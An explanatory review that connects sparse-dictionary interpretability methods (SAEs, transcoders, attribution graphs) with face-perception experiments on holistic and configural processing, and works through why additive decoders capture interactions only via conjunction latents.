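# Sparse feature dictionaries and configural computation in neural networks

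## Feature dictionaries, circuits and the meaning of "configural"

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a long learned list of directions. For a given input, a method describes the network's internal state as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, which should come close to the actual state. Circuit methods then trace how dictionary entries influence one another from one stage of the network to the next.

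Psychologists who study face perception have long distinguished recognizing a face by its parts from recognizing it by their arrangement. According to *Implications of holistic face processing in autism and schizophrenia*, researchers agree almost universally that people do not perceive a face by adding up evidence from its nameable parts. A sparse dictionary describes a network's activity as a sum of features, so it might capture recognition by parts well and miss recognition by arrangement. Testing this requires some vocabulary from both fields.

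### Activations, layers, neurons and attention

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them in a series of steps called layers. The numbers at each step are the network's activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation space and directions in it.

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (word fragments in a text, small patches in an image) and keeps one activation vector for each. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the original input vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

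Two components do the writing, and one of them is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the MLP neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU lets a single neuron detect when two inputs are both on. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU will output 1 when both inputs are on and 0 in the other three cases.

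Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the other token's value flows into the first. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised, holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is a property such as "written in French". If the hypothesis is right, the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum,

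h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. In an example from *How to track your tangent space* (2026), the vector for "Paris" might be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, with nothing from baseball.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version looks false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples: language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. Almost no finding could refute the weak version. Sparse dictionaries require an intermediate version, in which most of what matters in a given layer is close enough to linear.

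Lee and colleagues also describe a case showing that a representation can look non-linear merely because the researcher probed for the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that predicts moves in Othello, using linear probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of the activations. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. A stone's colour can be worked out from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but not by a weighted sum of those two facts.

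Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works only if few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature raises the number by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes no mistake unless both occur together. If each occurs independently on 1 per cent of inputs, this decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for half. When both features are present, the number is 0, just as when neither is, so no decoder can tell those two situations apart.

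Superposition, then, causes little interference because features rarely occur together, but a computation about combinations has to detect when they do. A network that relies on a combination would therefore benefit from storing it some other way. How far the toy results apply to large models remains open. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks but said it was very unclear whether the results extend to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

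### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions with few in use at a time, one can try to recover the directions by looking for a dictionary that rebuilds each activation vector from few entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network of its own. Its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = D z + b_d

where x is an activation vector from the network under study. Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. Each column of the matrix D is an atom, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. The vectors b_e and b_d are learned constants, and papers often write plain b for either. There are many more latents than numbers in x. Training minimises

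loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second penalizes latent activity with weight λ, which pushes most latents to zero. Designers usually fix the atoms at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening every atom to compensate.

Suppose, for example, that x has two dimensions and the network uses three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. This arrangement is also from Shi and colleagues. Suppose also that the SAE has found all three directions, uses them as its atoms and as the rows of W_e, and has zero biases. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving z =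 (2, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs x exactly as 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). If feature 2 is also present, at strength 1, then x = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder now gets 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only latent 1 is active after ReLU.

| Feature strengths | Activation x | Latents z | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
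| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second row, the SAE misses feature 2, and this shows up as reconstruction error. The third row is worse because the error doesn't reveal the failure. Three features are present, but their directions cancel in the SAE's input, so no latent is active and the reconstruction is perfect.

The sparsity penalty can also make latents slightly too small. In the first row, with λ = 0.1, lowering the latent from 2 to 1.95 reduces the penalty by 0.005 and raises the error by only 0.0025, so the total loss falls. Later designs change the rule for which latents are active, partly to avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold. In both designs, the decoder still only adds together the contributions of the active latents.

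A more consequential side effect of the training penalty is that it can favour a single latent for a combination of features. In the second row, an exact reconstruction from the atoms for features 1 and 2 would need latents at 2 and 1, a total activity of 3. A fourth atom pointing straight at (1.5, 0.87) would give the same reconstruction alone, with an activity of 1.73. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argued more generally that when two features often occur together, the penalty favours one latent for the pair, and a rarer third feature may end up with no latent. Till suspected that a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose arises in this way, from one feature for the word and another for the context. Such a latent may reflect only the training penalty, or the network may have computed the combination and stored it as a feature in its own right. The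 dictionary alone cannot distinguish these cases, so finding a latent for "red square" is weak evidence that the network combines colour and shape.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

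### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

An SAE decomposes a layer's activations but doesn't model how they were computed. A transcoder also has sparse latents and an additive decoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace computation backwards through a model. The method starts from a late latent, finds the earlier latents and attention heads that contributed to it, and repeats the step for each of those. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one.

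A crosscoder has one set of latents for several layers. Its encoder sums contributions from all these layers before applying the nonlinearity, and each latent has a separate atom for every layer it helps reconstruct, so a feature that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents crosscoders as an improvement on SAEs, which explain neither how a layer's activations arise nor how later layers process them. It adds that crosscoders without circuits still leave much unexplained.

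An attribution graph covers a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder latents at each layer and position, and the model's output scores. Each edge's value is the source's activity multiplied by a connection weight, so a latent with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to its target's input. To make the edges add up properly, researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt and add back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The substitute model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the match is much worse without these adjustments. Barez and colleagues report that when Ameisen and colleagues replaced all MLP outputs in an 18-layer model, its top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts. Because the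 attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information attention carried but not why the model attended to particular positions.

### Parts, features and configural computation

Face researchers and interpretability researchers use the word "feature" differently. Face researchers often use it for an eye or a nose. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational"*, also write of emergent features, which exist only when several components come together, such as the area of a square, which none of its four sides has alone. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property that a network represents, and some, including Templeton and colleagues, also use it for the units of the dictionary. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, keep those last two senses apart, and the distinction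 is worth adopting. A *part* is a piece of the stimulus, such as an eye. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, whether or not any dictionary has found it. A *latent* is a unit of a dictionary. Separating features from latents matters in practice because the latents can change while the network's features stay the same. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents reappear.

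A computation is configural when the effect of one part depends on the other parts or on the relations between them. For two parts with two versions each, say eyes A or a and mouth B or b, the interaction contrast measures this dependence in a response r:

r(A,B) − r(A,b) − r(a,B) + r(a,b)

If the parts contribute separately, the four terms of the contrast cancel. For the neuron that computes "both", the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The definition covers at least three different things.

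The simplest kind of configural response is to a conjunction of parts. The detector responds only when certain parts appear together, perhaps each in roughly the right place. An example is a detector for "two eyes above a nose above a mouth", a coarse arrangement that face researchers call the first-order relations of a face.

Metric relations are continuous quantities that hold between parts, such as the distance between the eyes, which cannot be determined from either eye alone. The face literature calls these second-order relations. *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion* (Utz and Carbon, 2026) explains that all faces share the same first-order arrangement, so telling individuals apart depends on subtler spatial differences of this kind.

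A whole-template system compares the entire stimulus with a stored pattern, without a separate stage that registers parts. Piepers and Robbins find little support for this as a full account of human face perception, because it would need a new template for every viewpoint, expression and hairstyle, and because there is evidence that parts contribute independently. They prefer a model in which part-based and holistic processing run in parallel.

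The literature is less orderly than this division suggests. *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?* sets out similar levels, but its middle level binds parts into a whole without requiring a stored template. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* describes another view, that holistic processing is a learned habit of attention that viewers cannot switch off for an upright, aligned face. Defining configural computation by dependence between parts avoids choosing among these theories and gives a test that applies equally well to networks and people.

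### Result, reconstruction, mechanism

Asking whether a dictionary "captures" a configural computation runs together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Result: does the network represent the outcome of the computation? For colour and shape, one would want to read off its activations whether the square or the circle is the red one.
2. Reconstruction: does the dictionary's reconstruction preserve that outcome? The direct test is to put x̂ in place of x and see whether the outcome, and the behaviour that relies on it, survives.
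3. Mechanism: do the latents and the connections between them explain how the network computed the outcome? A good explanation should predict what happens when someone changes one part and leaves the others alone.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer, six-level scale that loosely matches the three questions. The first two levels, that activations carry a feature and that a stated type of decoder can read it accurately, concern the result. The fourth, that the model behaves the same when the reconstruction is substituted, concerns reconstruction. The fifth and sixth, that interventions act through the claimed pathway and that the account predicts cases it was not fitted to, concern mechanism. The third level, recovery of the network's own feature directions, matches none of the three questions. A dictionary could preserve the result perfectly with directions that the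 network does not use.

The answers differ for the neuron that computes "both". This neuron outputs the conjunction as a single number. An SAE on that layer can give the conjunction one latent and reconstruct it without error, so the first two answers are yes. But the SAE doesn't show that the network computed the conjunction by adding two inputs and subtracting a threshold. A transcoder across the same layer could show this if one of its latents had learned those weights.

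Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, does not show whether an SAE preserves the outcome of a configural computation. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use that direction. An SAE that explains 65 per cent of the variance may therefore keep the outcome intact or lose it completely.

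## How face perception experiments separate parts from configuration

Four effects supply most of the evidence that people recognise faces by more than their separate parts. Turning a face upside down makes it hard to remember. Joining the top half of a familiar face to the bottom half of another makes the top half hard to name. A nose is easier to recognise in the face it belongs to than alone. A face with its eyes and mouth flipped looks grotesque only when the face is upright. These effects differ considerably in how well they separate the arrangement of parts from the parts themselves.

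### The inversion effect

Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, tested whether turning pictures upside down impairs memory for faces more than for other familiar things. The experiment compared photographs of men's faces with photographs of houses, silhouettes of aeroplanes and cartoon stick figures in motion. In each round, 26 students studied 40 pictures for three seconds each, with two of the four materials mixed together. They then saw pairs of one old and one new picture and picked the old one. Every student completed two rounds with all the pictures upright and two with all of them inverted, and saw all four materials both ways up. There were 12 pairs per material, so guessing would give about six errors.

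| Material | Mean errors, upright | Mean errors, inverted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 | 3.46 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 | 1.19 |
| Men in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 | 0.20 |

Houses also became harder when shown upside down, but the increase in difficulty was larger for faces. This comparison with other materials shows that a general difficulty with upside-down pictures can't be the whole explanation.

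Faces were the easiest material to remember when upright, so they may simply have had the most to lose from inversion. Yin therefore compared line drawings of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume, which were easier to remember than the faces. With inversion, errors out of nine pairs rose from 1.35 to 2.69 for faces and from 0.48 to 0.78 for costumes. This answers the objection reasonably well, although memory for the costumes was so close to perfect that the errors may understate the effect of inversion on them.

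The inversion effect is still very large in recent data. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, tested 202 young adults in Britain and Malaysia. On each trial, a participant saw a face from the front for 400 milliseconds and then chose the same person from three faces seen at an angle. Accuracy was 79 per cent for upright faces and 54 per cent for inverted faces, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The effect size d was 2.10, meaning that the average difference was about twice its standard deviation across people.

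The inversion effect cannot show which aspect of a face matters. An inverted photograph contains the same parts at the same distances, but both the parts and the whole are in an unfamiliar orientation. Utz and Carbon caution that inversion disturbs several kinds of face processing at once. Piepers and Robbins class it as only an indirect measure of holistic processing, since objects also show a smaller inversion effect. Yin got a clue by asking participants how they had remembered the pictures. For most materials they had looked for a distinguishing detail, but for upright faces they had mostly relied on a general impression. None of them could rely on a general impression for inverted faces.

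### The composite task

In *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (1987), Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When the halves line up, they look like a third person, and viewers have trouble identifying either half. In the control condition, the experimenter shifts one half sideways. This keeps the information and the task the same, but the halves no longer form a face. The composite effect is the extra time viewers take, or the extra errors they make, when the halves are aligned. The control rules out the explanation that a second person's features are distracting wherever they appear.

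Hole extended the effect to strangers' faces in *Configurational factors in the perception of unfamiliar faces* by having people match faces instead of naming them. Leong and colleagues also used a matching task. Participants saw two composites for 200 milliseconds each, half a second apart, and judged whether the top halves were the same. They had been told to ignore the bottom halves, which always differed. When the top halves were the same, accuracy was 81 per cent with misaligned halves and 74 per cent with aligned ones (d = 0.58).

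Researchers disagree about how to score the matching version. The standard score uses only trials on which the top halves are the same. Piepers and Robbins defend this because fusion makes no clear prediction for different top halves, which could look more or less alike depending on the bottom halves. Critics reply that a lower score on "same" trials could reflect a greater tendency to answer "different". They prefer a complete design, in which the bottom halves match or differ independently of the top halves. In that design, the evidence for holistic processing is that a conflicting bottom half reduces sensitivity more when the halves are aligned than when they are misaligned. Piepers and Robbins object that the complete design has produced apparent holistic processing of misaligned novel objects, which is hard to believe.

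It is also unclear what breaking up the face disrupts. A large vertical gap between the halves weakens holistic processing too. Earlier researchers thought this was because such a long face is biologically implausible, but Curby (2026), in *Breakdown of holistic face processing with vertical displacement*, attributes it to a loss of perceptual grouping, the general tendency to see nearby or continuous elements as one object. If this is right, part of the composite effect may have little to do with faces specifically.

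### The part-whole task

In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, Tanaka and Farah (1993) defined a holistic representation as one without an internal part structure. They reasoned that if people store an object as a set of parts, a part should be relatively easy to recognise on its own. In their task, participants first learn whole faces, such as Bill's. In the whole condition, they choose between Bill's face with his own nose and Bill's face with John's nose. In the part condition, they choose between the two noses alone. The effect is how much better participants do in the whole condition than in the part condition.

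The rest of Bill's face is identical in the two options, so seeing it would not help someone who simply compared noses. Yet participants in the original experiment were 77 per cent accurate with the whole face and 65 per cent accurate with the isolated part, according to Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015). For houses, accuracy was 79 per cent with the whole house and 81 per cent with the isolated part. In Leong and colleagues' data, participants scored 78 per cent with whole faces and 68 per cent with parts, an effect size (d) of 1.22.

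The results for houses rule out the explanation that parts of any object are easier to recognise in context. Wang (2019) recounts in *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* that Tanaka and Farah also found no whole advantage for scrambled or inverted faces. Scrambled faces contain all the usual parts, so having the eyes and mouth in view is not enough to produce the advantage.

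The main objection is that participants learned whole faces, and people often remember better when the test resembles the learning situation, which psychologists call encoding specificity. Leder and Carbon had participants learn isolated parts instead, and those parts were then harder to recognise in a whole face than alone. Encoding specificity predicts this result, but so does the idea that a surrounding face changes how a nose looks, so the result does not favour either explanation.

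### Why both tasks need inverted faces

Poor selective attention could also explain the composite effect. Viewers may fail to narrow their attention to the top half, and a bottom half directly underneath may intrude more than one shifted to the side. McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, argue that inverted faces are the way to control for both this problem and encoding specificity. The inverted version of a task has the same images, timing, instructions and responses, so poor selective attention should still produce a composite effect, and the match between learning and test should still produce a part-whole effect. If either effect disappears when the faces are inverted, these factors cannot explain it when the faces are upright.

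Suppose misaligning the halves raises accuracy by 10 points for upright faces and by 4 points for inverted ones. If attention contributes equally in both orientations, only 6 of the 10 points could reflect holistic perception.

In the earlier experiments that McKone and colleagues reviewed, the effects for inverted faces averaged about zero in both tasks. In their own experiments, however, inverted faces sometimes produced large composite effects, which depended in complicated ways on the participants and the stimuli, and one experiment found a part-whole effect for inverted faces. They also concluded that the composite task is valid only when participants judge the top half of the face, which contains the eyes. Many recent studies nevertheless leave out the inverted condition. Leong and colleagues, for example, presented inverted faces only in their inversion task, so their composite and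 part-whole scores may partly reflect attention and memory.

The control depends on the assumption that people don't process inverted faces holistically at all. McKone and colleagues infer this from the illusions, which nobody seems to see in inverted faces however long they look. Other researchers think people do process inverted faces holistically, only more weakly, and some experiments with the complete design have found a smaller composite effect for inverted faces. If those researchers are right, comparing upright with inverted faces underestimates holistic processing. That seems acceptable, since the control is more likely to miss a real effect than to produce a false one.

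### The Thatcher illusion

Peter Thompson made the first "Thatcherised" face in 1980 by turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The result looks grotesque when the face is upright and almost normal when it is inverted. Utz and Carbon showed 27 students ordinary and Thatcherised faces at seven orientations and asked whether each was grotesque. For faces of the participants' own race, correct answers to Thatcherised faces fell from 97.8 per cent upright to 72.9 per cent inverted, while correct answers to ordinary faces fell from 92.8 to 85.2 per cent. The students were therefore much less sensitive to the change when faces were inverted, but they still called 73 per cent of the inverted Thatcherised faces grotesque, against 15 per cent of the inverted ordinary ones.

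A useful control is to make a face odd without changing its arrangement. In *Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces*, participants rated faces from normal to bizarre at different orientations. Some faces had flipped or displaced eyes and mouths, and others had whitened eyes and blackened teeth. Ratings changed steadily with rotation for the recolored features but jumped between 90° and 120° for the spatial changes. Inversion therefore does not hide every kind of oddity in the same way.

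*The Role of Configurality in the Thatcher Illusion* (Mestry, Menneer and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual interpretation, the dual-mode hypothesis, which holds that inverting a face makes configural information less accessible while information about parts survives. The jump in the ratings fits this hypothesis well, but the evidence from response times is weaker. Utz and Carbon found that an S-shaped curve, steepest near 117°, closely described the times for own-race Thatcherised faces, but a straight line did better once they penalised the curve for its extra parameters.

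Thatcherised faces are also a flawed test of arrangement. Their eyes and mouth are upside down to the viewer when the face is upright, and the right way up when the face is inverted. A viewer who checked each part separately might therefore also find only the upright version strange. Faces with displaced parts avoid this problem because nothing in them is flipped.

### First-order relations, second-order relations and holistic processing

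Diamond and Carey (1986) introduced the terms first-order and second-order relations in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special* to explain the inversion effect. On their account, as Wang summarises it, a large effect occurs only if the members of a category share a first-order arrangement but differ in second-order relations, and the viewer has enough expertise to use those differences. Landscapes can differ in the spatial relations among their elements, but they share no standard arrangement, and Diamond and Carey found that they do not reliably produce a large inversion effect. Dog experts did show a large effect for the breeds they knew best. If this account is right, faces are special mainly because almost everyone is an expert on them.

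Two lines of evidence challenge this account. Piepers and Robbins report that dog experts show no composite effect for dogs, so expertise seems to produce one sign of face-like processing without the other. Second-order relations may also be unnecessary for an inversion effect. Civile, McLaren and McLaren (2016), in *The Face Inversion Effect*, discuss evidence that facial features can themselves produce one, although Leong and colleagues cite several experiments in which inverting single parts did not impair performance.

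"Holistic" is the most contested of the terms. Tanaka and Farah's strict definition amounts to the whole-template view, while many later researchers mean only that people integrate information from across the face. Behrmann and colleagues accept holistic processing in this looser sense but doubt that a single template explains it. Some researchers use "template" to mean the stored whole face, and others use it to mean the basic T-shape of two eyes above a nose and mouth.

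Researchers also disagree about how many processes there are. Maurer and colleagues distinguish three: detecting the first-order arrangement, integrating the parts into a whole, and registering second-order distances. Wang contrasts this with McKone's view that the last two are a single process. Many people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise familiar faces, can still tell that something is a face, which is decent evidence that the first process is separate. The other two are harder to separate. The composite task cannot do it, because replacing the bottom half of a face changes both the parts and the distances between them.

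Experiments can isolate configuration by using stimuli in which only distances matter. In *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli* (2025), Zeng, Lu and colleagues taught people to sort pentagons containing abstract symbols into two groups. In the configural condition, the symbols never changed, and the group depended on two distances. "Long and wide" and "short and narrow" patterns belonged to one group, and the two mixed combinations belonged to the other. In the control condition, the group depended on which symbols were present. After 300 training trials, the 20 participants who had learned the task well enough sorted altered versions of the patterns. In the configural condition, they were slower when the pattern was inverted, misaligned, only partly shown or had one symbol replaced. In the control condition, none of the first three changes reliably slowed them.

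Half an hour of practice with meaningless symbols was therefore enough to produce effects like the classic ones. This counts against the idea that the classic effects require faces or long expertise, although the inversion effects in the two conditions did not differ reliably from each other. The comparison also has a confound. In the control condition, each pattern contained two symbols from its own group and one from the other, so participants could always answer correctly by counting symbols. In the configural condition, neither distance helps alone, and no weighted sum of the two separates the groups. The difference between the conditions could therefore come from having to combine two pieces of information non-additively, whether or not they are distances. A fairer control would apply a rule of the same form to the symbols. Zeng and colleagues obtained similar results in artificial networks.

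### Do the tests measure the same thing?

If all these effects came from one holistic process, people who show a large effect on one test should tend to show a large effect on the others. *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing* counts at least a dozen tasks that supposedly measure holistic face processing and cites conflicting results on whether the two most popular ones correlate. Leong and colleagues gave the same people all three standard tests and the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which participants learn six faces and later pick them out from others.

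| Effect | Correlation with inversion effect | Correlation with part-whole effect | Correlation with face memory | Reliability (British, Malaysian participants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | – | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.56, 0.67 |
| Part-whole | 0.19 | – | 0.31 | 0.42, 0.68 |
| Composite | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.44, 0.66 |

The modest reliability of these scores lowers the correlations between them, but noise alone cannot explain the pattern. The usual correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, would raise the correlation between the inversion and part-whole effects from 0.19 to roughly 0.33. It would leave the correlation between the inversion and composite effects near zero. In a factor analysis, face memory, inversion and part-whole loaded on one factor, while the composite effect was almost the only measure that loaded on a second.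 Together the two factors explained only 35 per cent of the variance.

This agrees with an earlier study by Rezlescu and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation between the inversion and part-whole effects and none between either of them and the composite effect. Changing the stimuli can also alter the result of one test but not another. Sulikowski, Favelle and colleagues (2023), in *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces*, found that inversion effects for chimpanzee, gibbon and marmoset faces did not differ reliably in size from the effect for human faces, but they found no convincing composite effect for any non-human primate. Similarly, Lee, Janssen and Estudillo (2022), in *A featural account for own-face processing*, found that inversion impaired recognition of participants' own faces, but misalignment made a difference only for the faces of friends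 and strangers.

These results may still be compatible with a single process. Nearly all adults may have as much of the ability behind the composite effect as is useful, in which case differences between people would be a poor measure of its importance. Leong and colleagues find another explanation more compelling, that the factors could reflect the tasks' response demands instead of two kinds of perception. The correct face or part was always among the options in their memory, inversion and part-whole tasks, whereas half of the composite task's design required judging whether two things matched when they might not. However, the evidence from other primates and from people's own faces does not depend on correlations between individuals, and it also suggests more than one process. The result on one of these tests is a poor basis for predicting the result on another.

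### Part-based explanations and replies

Some researchers think that viewers process the halves of a composite face separately. Fitousi found a composite effect, but changes in the irrelevant half did not disrupt speeded judgements as they would if the halves were inseparable. On this account, the composite effect reflects a failure of selective attention.

Cheng and Little tested the idea more directly in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025). They used schematic faces that varied only in eye spacing and mouth height. With 36 participants, these faces produced the composite effect under the complete design. A second experiment measured how long people took to classify faces when they had to consider both features. Making both features easy to judge affects response times differently if viewers pool the two halves into one stream of evidence than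 if they examine the halves one after the other or at the same time. In the best model, viewers examined the halves in sequence on some trials and in parallel on others. Misalignment increased the share of sequential trials.

This is good evidence that a composite effect can occur without pooling, but weaker evidence about ordinary face recognition. Only four people completed the experiment with aligned faces, and some made many errors; one misclassified a particular face 80 per cent of the time. An earlier experiment by Fifić and Townsend with similar faces found some signs of pooling.

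Defenders of holistic perception reply that general attention poorly explains what people see. The Himba of northern Namibia attend strongly to local detail in patterns made of small shapes, yet they experience the Thatcher illusion normally. Leong and colleagues found that a measure of global attention did not correlate with the composite effect (−0.08). An explanation based on attention must also account for why the composite effect so often vanishes when the face is inverted.

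The two sides disagree mostly about whether the cause is a fused percept or attention that viewers cannot confine to one half of the face. Both accept that an irrelevant bottom half changes responses to the top half, and that the change is larger when the halves are aligned. The response is therefore configural on either account, in the sense that it depends on the relations between parts.

### Keeping the judged part the same

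Changing the distances in a face to test for configural processing usually changes the parts too. Piepers and Robbins mention the space between the eyebrows and the hairline as an example of a second-order feature, but that space is also the forehead. A viewer or neuron sensitive only to forehead height would respond to a change in that distance without relating any part to another.

The composite and part-whole tasks avoid this problem because the piece people judge is the same image in both conditions. In the composite task, the same top half appears above an aligned or misaligned bottom half. In the part-whole task, the same two noses appear with or without Bill's face around them. If people judged the piece by itself, its surroundings could not affect their performance.

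The surroundings might still contribute evidence of their own, which adds to the evidence from the judged piece. Both designs limit this. The part-whole task puts the same surroundings in both answer options, so they don't favour either one. The composite task keeps the same bottom half and changes only its position, and the inverted version shows how much of the effect comes from viewers inadvertently attending to that half. An experimenter can make the same comparisons with any system that takes images as input, by presenting an unchanged patch in different surroundings and measuring the response.

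## What a sum of features can and cannot express

Suppose a unit in a vision network responds to composite faces with top half A or a and bottom half B or b. Its responses to the four combinations could be additive or configural.

| Top and bottom half | Additive unit | Configural unit | Best additive fit to the configural unit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A, b | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
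| a, B | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| a, b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Replacing a with A raises the additive unit's response by 1 whichever bottom half is present. The same change raises the configural unit's response by 1 when the bottom half is b and by 5 when it is B.

An additive model predicts each response as one number for the top half plus one for the bottom half. The least-squares fit comes from the averages. Faces with top half A average 6, faces with bottom half B average 6.5, and all four faces average 4.5, so the prediction for A with B is 6 + 6.5 − 4.5 = 8. The fit misses every response by 1, a quarter of the contrast in the responses. The fit's own contrast is zero, as it is for any additive model.

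Explained variance makes this failure look minor. The squared deviations of the four responses from their mean add up to 29, and the squared errors of the additive fit add up to 4, so the fit explains 86 per cent of the variance even though it captures none of the interaction.

### Adding a conjunction latent

If we add a conjunction latent that contributes 4 and is active only when A and B appear together, the halves can keep the additive unit's contributions of 5, 3, 4 and 2. The total is then exactly 9, 3, 4 and 2.

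A sparse dictionary can therefore reproduce a configural response even though its decoder only adds. The decoder is additive in the latents, but the latents need not be additive in the parts. For a whole activation vector, the decoder x̂ = D z + b gives

contrast of x̂ = D × (contrast of z)

because the four copies of b cancel. The reconstruction contains an interaction only if the latents do.

A linear decoder can express the result of a configural computation, here the latent's contribution of 4, without showing how the network computed it. Let s and t measure how strongly A and B are present, from 0 to 1. The network might compute 4 × ReLU(s + t − 1), a threshold on the summed evidence, or 4 × s × t, a product. Both give 4 for A with B and 0 for the other three composites, so the same latent fits either. For a face whose halves are both 50 per cent blends (s = t = 0.5), the threshold gives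 0 and the product gives 1. Telling the two computations apart therefore requires new stimuli or inspecting the network's weights.

Training is also unlikely to separate the parts from their combination in this way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that under the standard penalty on total latent activity, an optimal dictionary has no latent that is active only when another is, unless their atoms coincide. The conjunction latent breaks this rule because it is active only when A's own latent is. The loss is lower when the conjunction latent carries the whole response of 9 and the part latents are silent. The proof concerns an idealised dictionary without an SAE's encoder, but Dorrell also checked about 3,700 latents of a real SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke the rule.

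### How many latents combinations need

If a face has 5 parts and each part comes in 20 versions, a dictionary with one latent for each version of each part has 100 latents. The parts form 10 pairs with 400 combinations each, so one latent for each combination would take 4,000. One latent for each whole face would take 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

That last number is large but not absurd, since the biggest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million latents. However, it covers only one kind of object, and with 10 parts it would grow to about 10 trillion. Learning a latent for a particular whole face also requires examples of that face in the training data. Covering pairs of parts takes far fewer latents, but pair latents can't express an interaction that exists only among three or more parts.

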